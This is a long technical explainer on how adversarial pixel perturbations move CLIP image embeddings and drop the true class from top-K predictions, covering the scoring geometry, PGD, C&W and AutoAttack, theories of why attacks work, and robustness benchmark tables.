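# How adversarial perturbations displace CLIP image embeddings and push the true class out of the top-K predictions

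## How CLIP classifies images without task-specific training

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, is a machine-learning model that matches images with written descriptions. It converts images and text into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. The better a text fits an image, the more closely their embeddings should point in the same direction. To classify a photograph, a user lists the names of the candidate classes and picks the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples and does no further training.

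An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, usually too small for a person to notice, computed to make a model make a mistake. In CLIP, the perturbation moves the image's embedding, and the true class may drop from first place to second, or much further down the list of matches. Studies of attacks on CLIP usually report only whether the true class lost first place. Top-K accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the K best matches, gives some idea of how far it fell.

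### Training on pairs of images and texts

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, a model with two encoders. The image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Many attack experiments use ViT-B/32, a mid-sized Vision Transformer version with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The text encoder is a Transformer. A linear projection at the end of each encoder gives both outputs the same number of dimensions, and the model then scales every output vector to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

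To train CLIP, the OpenAI team collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives more than a billion values, only 32,768 of them for real pairs. The cross-entropy loss falls when the model assigns a high probability to each image's own text among all the texts in the batch, and to each text's own image among all the images. Training therefore raises the similarity of real pairs and lowers that of all the others, without using a list of categories.

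### The scoring rule

Write u for the embedding of an image and t_1, …, t_C for the class text vectors, one for each of C classes. A class text vector is the unit-length embedding of a prompt such as "A photo of a cat." The score of class j is the cosine similarity s_j = u·t_j, and CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(s_j / T) / [exp(s_1 / T) + … + exp(s_C / T)]

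T is the temperature, which CLIP learns during training from a starting value of 0.07. Radford and colleagues capped 1/T at 100 to keep training stable. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), a paper on defending CLIP at prediction time, gives 0.01 as the usual value of T, which puts 1/T at the cap.

Such a low temperature turns small differences in angle into large differences in probability. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.27 with "cat", 0.25 with "dog", 0.24 with "fox", 0.18 with "car" and 0.17 with "ship" (invented numbers). At T = 0.01, the cat gets 84% of the probability, the dog 11% and the fox 4%. At T = 1, the cat would get 21% and the ship 19%. The classes rank in the same order at both temperatures because dividing every score by the same positive number cannot reorder them. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) omits the temperature from the softmax,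 which doesn't change which class ranks first but does affect the gradients that an attacker computes.

The prompt usually contains more than the class name, partly because a single word can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird. The texts in the training data were also mostly full sentences. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the class name alone, and that averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer variant in which a language model writes several descriptions of each class and the classifier uses their average. The average of unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they are all identical,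 so it must be rescaled to unit length before its dot product with u equals the cosine.

### Decision regions, rank and the top-K set

Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure is a linear classifier with inputs and weights of length 1 and no bias term. What is unusual is the origin of the weights: the text encoder generates them from the class names. The geometry follows directly. The true class y scores at least as high as a competitor j when

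u·(t_y − t_j) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the margin of y over j. The two classes tie where the margin is zero, and the embeddings where this happens form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to t_y − t_j. The decision region of y is the set of embeddings u for which the inequality holds against every other class. With 1,000 classes, 999 inequalities define this region, though some may be redundant. *TIMA* (2024), a method for training CLIP to resist attacks, uses only the margin against the most confusing class, because the image keeps its correct label as long as y outscores that class.

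The rank of the true class counts all the competitors that are ahead:

rank of y = 1 + the number of classes j with u·(t_y − t_j) < 0.

The top-K set holds the K classes with the highest scores. Class y belongs to it when its rank is at most K, meaning that at most K − 1 margins are negative. Ties count in favour of y, consistent with the ≥ sign above. The decision region of y is its top-1 region, because no margin is negative there and y has rank 1. Each top-K region lies inside the top-(K + 1) region, since a rank of at most K is also at most K + 1. When K = C, the region covers every possible embedding.

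Suppose an attack changes the similarities in the invented example to 0.20 for "cat", 0.26 for "dog", 0.25 for "fox", 0.19 for "car" and 0.17 for "ship". The margin of "cat" is then −0.06 against "dog", −0.05 against "fox" and +0.01 against "car", so its rank is 3. The image is a failure under top-1 and top-2 accuracy but a success under top-3 accuracy.

The larger regions also differ in shape. The top-1 region is convex in the sense that the shortest path on the sphere between any two embeddings in it stays inside it, but the top-2 region may not be. For example, the dog alone may score higher than the cat at one embedding, and the fox alone at another. The cat is in the top 2 at both, but halfway between them the dog and the fox may both score higher, which puts the cat outside the top 2.

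Even on clean images, the best of the original CLIP models ranked the true ImageNet class first for 76.2% of images and in the top five for 95%, so the true class ranked second to fifth for nearly 19% of images.

The same top-K accuracy is more impressive when there are more classes. If a classifier ranked C classes at random, the true class would land in the top K with probability K/C. For top-5 accuracy, that is 50% with 10 classes, 5% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. A top-5 accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than chance on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, but a hundred times the chance level on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy can also fall below chance, because an attacker who knows the true class can push it below its average rank in a random order. A top-K accuracy well under K/C indicates that this has happened.

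These decision regions depend on the list of classes and the wording of the prompts. CLIP does not have the fixed output layer of an ordinary image classifier, which holds one set of trained weights per class. Adding a class to the list adds one condition to every existing decision region, so a region can shrink but never grow, and the rank of the true class can stay the same or get worse. Removing a class does the opposite. Changing the prompt rotates the class text vectors and tilts the boundaries, and a later section covers how this affects attacks. None of these changes alters the embedding of a given image, clean or attacked, because the image encoder does not take the class names as input.

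### What the attacker knows and may change

In the usual experiments, the attacker changes only the image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, formally define this kind of attack for classifiers in general. The attacker starts with an image x that the model classifies correctly and may replace it with any valid image whose distance from x is at most ε. The attack succeeds if the model's first choice is no longer the true class. Distance here mostly means the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 4/255, every colour value of every pixel can move up or down by as much as 4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, about 1.6% of the full range. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use the number of altered pixels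 (L0) and Euclidean distance (L2), and acknowledge that none of the three perfectly measures what people perceive.

The attacker normally has "white-box" access, meaning they know the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. In Su and Balogh's setup, the attacker also has the image's true label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, assume an attacker who knows everything about plain CLIP and nothing about any defence the operator has added. They argue that this matches practice, since CLIP's weights are public and operators keep such defences private. This assumption favours the defender, so robustness figures that rest on it are weak evidence of protection against an attacker who has found out how the defence works.

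An untargeted attack looks for any wrong answer, a targeted attack for one chosen wrong class. The standard untargeted objective is to maximise the cross-entropy loss −log p_y. With z_j = s_j/T for the scaled scores (the logits), the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum over all j ≠ y of p_j ∇z_j.

The first term lowers the image's similarity to the true class, and the second raises its similarity to each competitor in proportion to that competitor's current probability. At CLIP's low temperature, almost all of this increase goes to the nearest one or two competitors. After the image is misclassified, the loss keeps growing roughly in line with the gap between the leading competitor and the true class. It has no term for the number of classes ranked above the true class.

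Some attack objectives need no label. Xing and colleagues describe an attack, from earlier work by Schlarmann and others, that maximises the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of the altered and original images.

### PGD, C&W and AutoAttack

**PGD** (projected gradient descent) is the most common attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. PGD starts from the clean image or a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result back into the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. On networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000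 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

**C&W**, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. It minimises the perturbation's size plus a constant c times a penalty, and searches over c to balance the two terms. The penalty is the amount by which the highest other logit still exceeds the target class's logit. A parameter κ sets the margin by which the target must win; the original experiments mostly use κ = 0. Croce and Hein use an untargeted version of this quantity, the highest competing logit minus the true one, as a loss in PGD with a fixed budget. For CLIP, this loss is the true class's smallest margin, negated and divided by T, and it is positive exactly when the embedding has left the decision region. "CW" in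 a results table can refer to either procedure.

**AutoAttack** is the answer of Croce and Hein to cases in which PGD fails and a model looks more robust than it is. One cause is a fixed step size. Another is the scale of the logits: when the model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds:

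- APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD-DLR, the same with a loss that divides the margin by another difference of logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect, aimed in turn at 9 target classes;
- FAB, which seeks the smallest successful perturbation, also for 9 targets;
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

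On 49 defended models, none of them CLIP, the attack ensemble found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded 10 points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 79.67% under APGD-CE alone and 40.22% under the full ensemble. Dividing logits by T = 0.01 is a kind of rescaling that can cause this problem. The danger for CLIP is probably modest, because at a similarity gap of 0.1 the competing class still has about 1/22,000 of the true class's probability, which is small but well above zero, and because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

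The choice of attack also affects the true class's rank. FAB returns images on or just past a decision boundary, and going further does not improve the C&W objective when κ = 0. If an embedding has crossed only one boundary, the true class is still in second place. PGD with the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing until its steps run out, so it has far more opportunity to move the true class below rank K. Robust top-1 accuracy does not distinguish a true class in second place from one below rank K.

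Attack settings vary from paper to paper. Su and Balogh use ten PGD steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255. Liu and colleagues use ten steps at 1/255 for a ResNet-50 CLIP, and 100 steps at 4/255 for two Vision Transformers. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) adds 100-step PGD, CW and the full AutoAttack to evaluations at 1/255 and 2/255. *Robust CLIP* (2024) uses only the first two components of AutoAttack, with 100 iterations each.

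## How a small pixel change becomes a large change in the embedding

CLIP ViT-B/32 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers in total. Changing one of them by 1/255 has almost no effect on the embedding, but an attacker can change all 150,528 so that the effects add up.

### Adding up small effects

Let m(x) be the margin of the true class y over a competitor j for the image x, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the pixels. The entry g_i is the rate at which the margin rises as pixel value i rises. For a small perturbation δ,

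m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g_1δ_1 + … + g_nδ_n,

where n is the number of pixel values. The budget allows each δ_i to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore minimise each term separately, by lowering the pixel value by ε where g_i is positive and raising it by ε where g_i is negative. Each term then equals −ε|g_i|, and the margin changes by

−ε(|g_1| + … + |g_n|).

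As long as the approximation holds, no other perturbation within the budget lowers the margin further.

Suppose the entries of g have an average absolute value of 0.0001 (a number invented for this example). Their absolute values then add up to about 15.05, so an attack with ε = 1/255 lowers the margin by 0.059. In the earlier example, "cat" led "dog" by 0.02, so after the attack "cat" would trail by 0.039. At T = 0.01, the probability of "dog" would go from about a seventh of the probability of "cat" to about 50 times as large.

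Random noise of the same size changes the margin far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every entry of g has size 0.0001 and the signs of δ are random, the typical change in the margin is ε × 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.00015. The attack changes the margin √150,528, or about 388, times as much. This factor is lower if the entries of g differ in size. For example, it is about 310 if they follow a normal distribution.

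In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument for linear models and proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. One of their experiments shows how rarely random noise points in a harmful direction. They attacked handwritten-digit classifiers using the fast gradient sign method with a large budget, ε = 0.25 of the pixel range. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training with random noise of ±ε on every pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

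*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a wide class of fully connected and convolutional networks before training, the first-order effect of a perturbation of fixed size ε grows as √n, where n is the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected it to grow in proportion to n. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with n inputs weights of average size proportional to 1/√n, so the sum of their absolute values grows as n/√n = √n. In the paper's experiments, this growth persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies n by 49, which would make the first-order effect of the same ε seven times larger. The proof does not cover CLIP's Vision Transformers, so for them the factor of seven is only a guess.

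The same calculation gives a minimum for how far the embedding moves. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the unit-length embedding u with respect to the pixels, the embedding moves by approximately Jδ, and the margin changes by the dot product of Jδ and t_y − t_j. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the two class text vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 (also invented), t_y − t_j has length 0.447, so a margin change of 0.059 requires a displacement of at least 0.13. Changing each pixel value by one step in 255 would therefore turn the embedding by at least 7.6 degrees.

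### Where the linear estimate fails

The formula cannot hold for large budgets. At ε = 16/255, the invented gradient gives a margin change of 0.94. But with t_y − t_j of length 0.447, every margin lies between −0.447 and 0.447, so none can change by more than 0.89. The estimate can also be wrong at much smaller budgets, because g changes with the image, and a sign that was right for the clean image may be wrong halfway to the attacked one. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient after every small step.

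Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured how an attack's effect depends on the number of steps. They attacked OpenFlamingo, a model that writes captions and uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 as its image encoder, on 100 photographs at ε = 1/255. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people. The CIDEr score was 73.88 after one attack step, 38.57 after 10, 19.39 after 100 and 7.49 after 5,000. Without an attack, the model scored 84.01 on a larger sample from the same collection. Forcing the model to produce a sentence chosen by the attacker took more steps. This attack succeeded on none of the images after 10 steps, 12% after 100 and 83% after 5,000. The gradient in these attacks also passes through a language model, so attacking a zero-shot classifier may take fewer steps.

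*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear account more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and apply a different linear function in each. The paper shows how to compute exactly where a straight line between two images crosses from one region to the next. The line from a clean image to an attacked one crossed many regions, and lines in the direction of the fast gradient sign method tended to cross more of them than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear account.

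The sum over pixels can still be a good estimate when the line crosses many regions, because neighbouring regions can have nearly identical gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms could dominate for perturbations of finite size, but in their experiments the first-order term was the largest. The linear sum therefore helps explain why attacks with tiny budgets work, but it is a poor estimate of how far a long attack can move the embedding.

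### Attacks with and without the true label

An attack on the margin needs the true label, and its direction depends on the class text vectors. Schlarmann and Hein's attacks also use text. Their untargeted attack lowers the probability of a correct caption, and their targeted attack raises the probability of a chosen sentence.

The label-free attack mentioned earlier needs only the image encoder. If f(x) is the encoder's output before scaling to length 1, the attacker maximises

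‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

within the budget. In first-order terms, this attack looks for the perturbation that the encoder stretches most, in whatever direction the embedding then moves. *Robust CLIP* uses this objective for training. At each training step, PGD looks for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from the one the original CLIP gave the clean image, and the training then adjusts the encoder to shorten that distance.

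The attack has to start from a random point within the budget because the gradient of the squared distance is zero at the clean image, where the distance is at its minimum. The attack can increase the distance by changing only the length of f(x), which has no effect on zero-shot classification. Scaling the clean and perturbed embeddings to length 1 first prevents this. Their squared distance then equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the attack can increase it only by turning the embedding.

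Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, developed a label-free attack on the encoder's internal layers. It lowers the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean representations of every image patch at every layer. They chose cosine similarity because CLIP's training compares embeddings by direction, and the attack did more damage than one that maximised the Euclidean distance between the same representations. With a budget of 8/255 and 250 steps, the perturbations degraded more than 20 models built on CLIP for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. The attacker needed no access to these models. However, the budget is larger than most attacks on CLIP use, and none of the four tasks is zero-shot classification.

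Attacks aimed at other networks also move CLIP embeddings. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, attacked four ordinary classifiers and passed the resulting images to CLIP. On the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the fast gradient sign method clearly lowered the cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings, even at small perturbation budgets. The average embedding moved further as the budget grew. A simple detector based on this movement separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 93.9% (50% is chance), but reached only 66.3% against the minimal perturbations of C&W. An embedding can move this way without changing CLIP's own prediction.

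### Why a large displacement can leave the prediction unchanged

Every class text vector has length 1, so an image's similarity to any class changes by at most the length of the displacement. *Robust CLIP* proves a version of this bound for embeddings before they are scaled to length 1, where the change in similarity is at most twice the distance between the two embeddings, divided by the length of the longer one. The theorem compares two encoders on the same image, but the same algebra applies to one encoder and two images.

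A displacement therefore cannot change the prediction from y to j if it is shorter than the distance from u to the boundary between them. That distance is the margin divided by the length of t_y − t_j. With a margin of 0.02 and a length of 0.447, it is 0.045, so turning u by about 2.6 degrees in the right direction is enough to misclassify the image.

A much longer displacement in another direction may leave the prediction unchanged. With ten classes, the true class has nine margins, and the nine vectors t_y − t_j span at most nine dimensions of ViT-B/32's 512-dimensional embedding space. If the part of u within those dimensions has length 0.1, reversing the rest of u would give a unit vector at a distance of 1.99 from u, where the maximum is 2. All nine margins would stay the same. There may be no pixel perturbation that produces this reversal, but the example shows that distance alone does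 not determine the prediction.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the differences between class text vectors can span all 512 dimensions. If they do, a shift in any direction changes at least one margin between classes. A large displacement will usually reorder some classes, though the true class can still stay first.

Maximizing the distance an embedding moves is an indirect way for an attacker who knows the class list to push the true class out of the top K. Limiting that distance is still useful to a defender because it protects predictions for any class list.

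### Exponential misalignment

The sum over pixels explains how an attack exploits the gradient, but not why training produces an encoder with such a gradient. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation. They study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a concept, which they call the concept's perceptual manifold. They hypothesize that this set spreads through so much of image space that every image lies close to it.

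For an ordinary classifier, the set contains the images that the network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9. For CLIP, it contains the images whose cosine similarity with a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" is at least 0.6. This threshold is very strict, since real photographs score only about 0.3 with such prompts and white noise scores about 0.25.

To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of uniform random noise. They use gradient ascent to raise the probability or similarity, clip the pixel values to the valid range after each step, and stop when the image crosses the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of the set in two ways, from up to a million samples:

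- The participation ratio is (λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²), where D is the number of pixel values and the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. If the samples vary equally along k axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is k.
- The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension d, the ratio of these distances exceeds a value μ with probability μ^(−d), so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. An accurate estimate needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, so the results for networks are lower bounds.

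| Network and concepts | Pixel values | Participation ratio: network / photographs | Two nearest neighbours: network / photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 / 10 | at least 500 / about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 / 10 | at least 412 / 21 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a truck" | 3,072 | 2,652 / 11 | at least 420 / 23 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 / about 20 | at least 3,450 / about 45 |

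The gap is called "exponential" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The CLIP samples looked like noise to a person. A prompt of random letters gave dimensions statistically indistinguishable from those of the meaningful prompts. Gradient ascent can thus turn CLIP's image embedding towards meaningless text as well as towards a description of a bedroom. These searches had no perturbation budget, so they do not show that an attacker can do the same to a photograph within a budget of 1/255.

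To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues first use a toy model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. An attack at 8/255 on an image of this size can cover a squared distance of at most 3.0. The toy model therefore reproduces the trend but does not bring the set within an attacker's reach.

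The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers with robust accuracies from 0% to at least about 71%. More robust networks tended to have lower-dimensional sets. Searches that started from a random image ended at a squared distance of about 600 from it for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest. Searches from photographs covered slightly shorter distances, but the ranking of the networks was similar. ImageNet classifiers showed the same trends. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had participation ratios of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs. Some samples from their lowest-dimensional sets were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

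The causal claim calls for caution because a low measured dimension could be a result of robustness rather than its cause. The sampling procedure is itself an attack that starts from noise. If a network is easy to attack, the search stops after a small change, and the samples keep almost all the variation of the initial noise, which has a participation ratio close to D. If a network is hard to attack, the search has to change the image more and can impose more structure on it, which could lower the measured dimension.

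The comparison with human perception is also uneven, because the figures of 10 to 45 describe collections of photographs, while the set of images that people would call a cat also includes noisy and slightly altered photographs, which vary in every pixel. For CLIP, the set at a threshold of 0.6 excludes ordinary photographs of cats, and it is not the decision region that an attacked image has to enter. CLIP's measured dimension is high, but the robustness comparison used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, so it doesn't establish that reducing the dimension would make CLIP more robust.

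### Rival explanations and how to test them

Salvatore and colleagues say there is no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They reject local linearity as a sufficient explanation because iterative attacks work much better than single-step ones. Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2019, that images contain patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks learn these "non-robust features" because they improve accuracy on clean images. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks compress the whole set of images they assign to a class, rather than only ignoring particular features.

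This compression may not distinguish the two accounts, and recent work on superposition suggests how they could fit together. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can alter one feature by perturbing the many others that overlap with it. In toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents this overlap as a complement to the linear account, because linearity lets the attacker use gradients while the overlap determines which directions are sensitive. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds an experiment on synthetic data in which the researchers chose beforehand which features were robust. Adversarial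 training removed exactly the non-robust ones, which left fewer features to represent and so less overlap. A network that drops features might also respond to fewer directions in image space, which could produce the compression that Salvatore and colleagues observed.

Several experiments on CLIP could distinguish between these explanations. The linear explanation is the easiest to test, by comparing ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries for each image with the margin change that a strong attack achieves. If the two agree at ε = 1/255 but diverge at 4/255, linearity explains the first boundary crossing but little of the change after it.

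If non-robust features explain the change in the embedding, the perturbation should carry real evidence for the wrong class. To test this, a researcher could attack CLIP, label each attacked image with the class CLIP now predicts, and train a new classifier on these images and labels. If the classifier then recognises ordinary photographs, the perturbations contain patterns that occur in real images of those classes. A second test uses the random-letter prompt, which has no natural images and therefore no predictive patterns of its own. If small perturbations can raise an image's similarity to this prompt as easily as to a real class name, such patterns cannot be the whole explanation.

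To test the dimension hypothesis, researchers would have to lower the dimension of CLIP's sets without adversarial training, keep the size of the gradients fixed, and measure whether robust accuracy rises. If it rises only when the gradients shrink too, the high dimension is more likely a symptom of the large gradients than a separate cause.

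## How much accuracy attacked CLIP models lose, and what adversarial training restores

Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range is enough to make CLIP misclassify nearly every image it would otherwise get right. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used PGD-10 with this limit to attack undefended CLIP models on 16 datasets. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, which uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

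| Dataset | Content | ViT-B/32: clean | ViT-B/32: attacked | ViT-L/14: clean | ViT-L/14: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 mixed classes | 57.8 | 0.2 | 69.9 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | small images, 10 classes | 86.1 | 0.6 | 93.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | small images, 100 classes | 57.2 | 0.3 | 65.0 | 0.1 |
| STL-10 | animals and vehicles | 96.2 | 12.3 | 99.4 | 14.1 |
| Caltech-101 | objects | 82.3 | 6.3 | 86.2 | 4.5 |
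| Caltech-256 | objects | 80.3 | 4.1 | 88.3 | 3.7 |
| Oxford Pets | cat and dog breeds | 84.2 | 0.2 | 93.5 | 0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | flower species | 62.7 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 0.5 |
| Food-101 | dishes | 80.4 | 0.1 | 90.8 | 0.1 |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 59.9 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 0.2 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 61.9 | 0.8 | 66.8 | 0.3 |
| Country211 | country of the photograph | 15.7 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | aircraft models | 17.3 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
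| EuroSAT | satellite images of land use | 34.2 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 0.1 |
| DTD | textures | 43.3 | 1.7 | 53.2 | 0.7 |
| PCAM | tissue samples, 2 classes | 48.9 | 24.8 | 49.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 60.5 | 3.3 | 69.8 | 1.7 |

### Model size and attack strength

The larger model is no more robust than the smaller one. Its average accuracy is 9.3 points higher before the attack and 1.6 points lower afterwards. Almost all of the gap under attack comes from PCAM, where both models do no better than guessing on clean images. Without PCAM, both average about 1.8% under attack. ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches than ViT-B/32, averages 63.6% on clean images and 1.0% on attacked ones. The accuracies under attack are so close to zero that they are weak evidence of which model is harder to attack.

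At a perturbation budget of 4/255, both 50-step PGD and the APGD attack from AutoAttack reduced ViT-B/16 to 0.0% accuracy in each of Nie and colleagues' four dataset groups. At the same budget, a label-free attack that only lowers the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean embeddings, without using the class list, left ViT-B/16 with 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Moving the embedding far enough, without targeting any class, was therefore enough to change nearly every top-1 prediction, even though a large displacement could in principle leave the prediction unchanged.

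The same paper reports one indirect result for a newer image encoder, which the developers of Qwen2.5-VL trained themselves. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that describes images in words, captioned only 18.0% of images correctly after an attack computed on other models. That attack used a budget of 16/255, so the figure is not comparable with those in the table.

### Why some datasets keep more accuracy

Both models keep several percent accuracy on STL-10 and the two Caltech datasets, but almost none on most others. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with PGD-10 at 1/255. Their undefended CLIP kept 14.67% accuracy on Caltech-101 but only 1.0% to 1.2% on ImageNet, Oxford Pets, Flowers-102 and SUN397. Its clean accuracies are close to those of ViT-B/32 in the table, yet it kept more than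 twice as much accuracy on Caltech-101 under attack. The exact accuracy left after an attack probably depends on details such as the prompts and the attack's step size.

Differences in margin are a plausible explanation. An image stays correctly classified if its embedding is further from the nearest decision boundary than the attack can push it in that direction. Most Caltech-101 classes are very different objects, so even the closest wrong class may match the image poorly. In Oxford Pets, the closest wrong class is usually another breed of the same animal.

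Similar class names alone do not make an image easier to attack. If t_y and t_j are close together, the margin is smaller, but a given displacement also changes it less.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how far image embeddings lie from the decision boundary. ViT-L/14 correctly classifies 93.5% of the pet images and 86.2% of the Caltech-101 images, but only 0.3% and 4.5% under attack. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the differences between datasets either. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have ten classes each, nine of them shared, but ViT-L/14's accuracy under attack is 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on STL-10. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels and look blurred when enlarged for CLIP, which may put their embeddings closer to the boundaries. To test the margin explanation, researchers would need to compare the datasets' clean margins with the displacements an attack achieves.

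Much of the remaining accuracy also reflects a weak attack. *Robust CLIP* reports an average accuracy of 0.3% for ViT-B/32 at the same budget, using two versions of APGD with 100 iterations each. The average covers 13 datasets, including Caltech-101, STL-10 and PCAM. Accuracies on the 13 datasets must therefore add up to less than 5 percentage points, so the model cannot have kept 12.3% on STL-10 or 24.8% on PCAM under this attack. At 2/255, ViT-L/14 scored 0.0% on Caltech-101, STL-10 and PCAM. The datasets seem to differ mainly in how much effort the attack needs to bring accuracy close to zero.

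### Comparison with supervised classifiers

CLIP usually fails at smaller adversarial perturbations than ordinary image classifiers do. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with classifiers of the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels, using 1,000 ImageNet images attacked at 8/255. Each table cell gives the supervised classifier's accuracy first and CLIP's second, in percent.

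| Architecture | Clean | Fast gradient sign method | BIM | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 / 59.9 | 8.3 / 5.9 | 0.1 / 0 | 57.9 / 30.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2 / 62.3 | 8.4 / 8.6 | 0 / 0 | 57.5 / 36.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 / 63.4 | 22.0 / 10.2 | 2.1 / 0 | 72.0 / 41.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 / 66.9 | 16.1 / 6.7 | 0.7 / 0 | 75.5 / 42.8 |

BIM, the basic iterative method, is a predecessor of PGD. Run for 12 steps, it defeated both the supervised and the CLIP models almost completely. NES is a weaker attack that has no access to the model's weights and estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. The two kinds of model differed more under NES, with the supervised ViT-B/32 losing about 7 points of accuracy and the CLIP version about 22.

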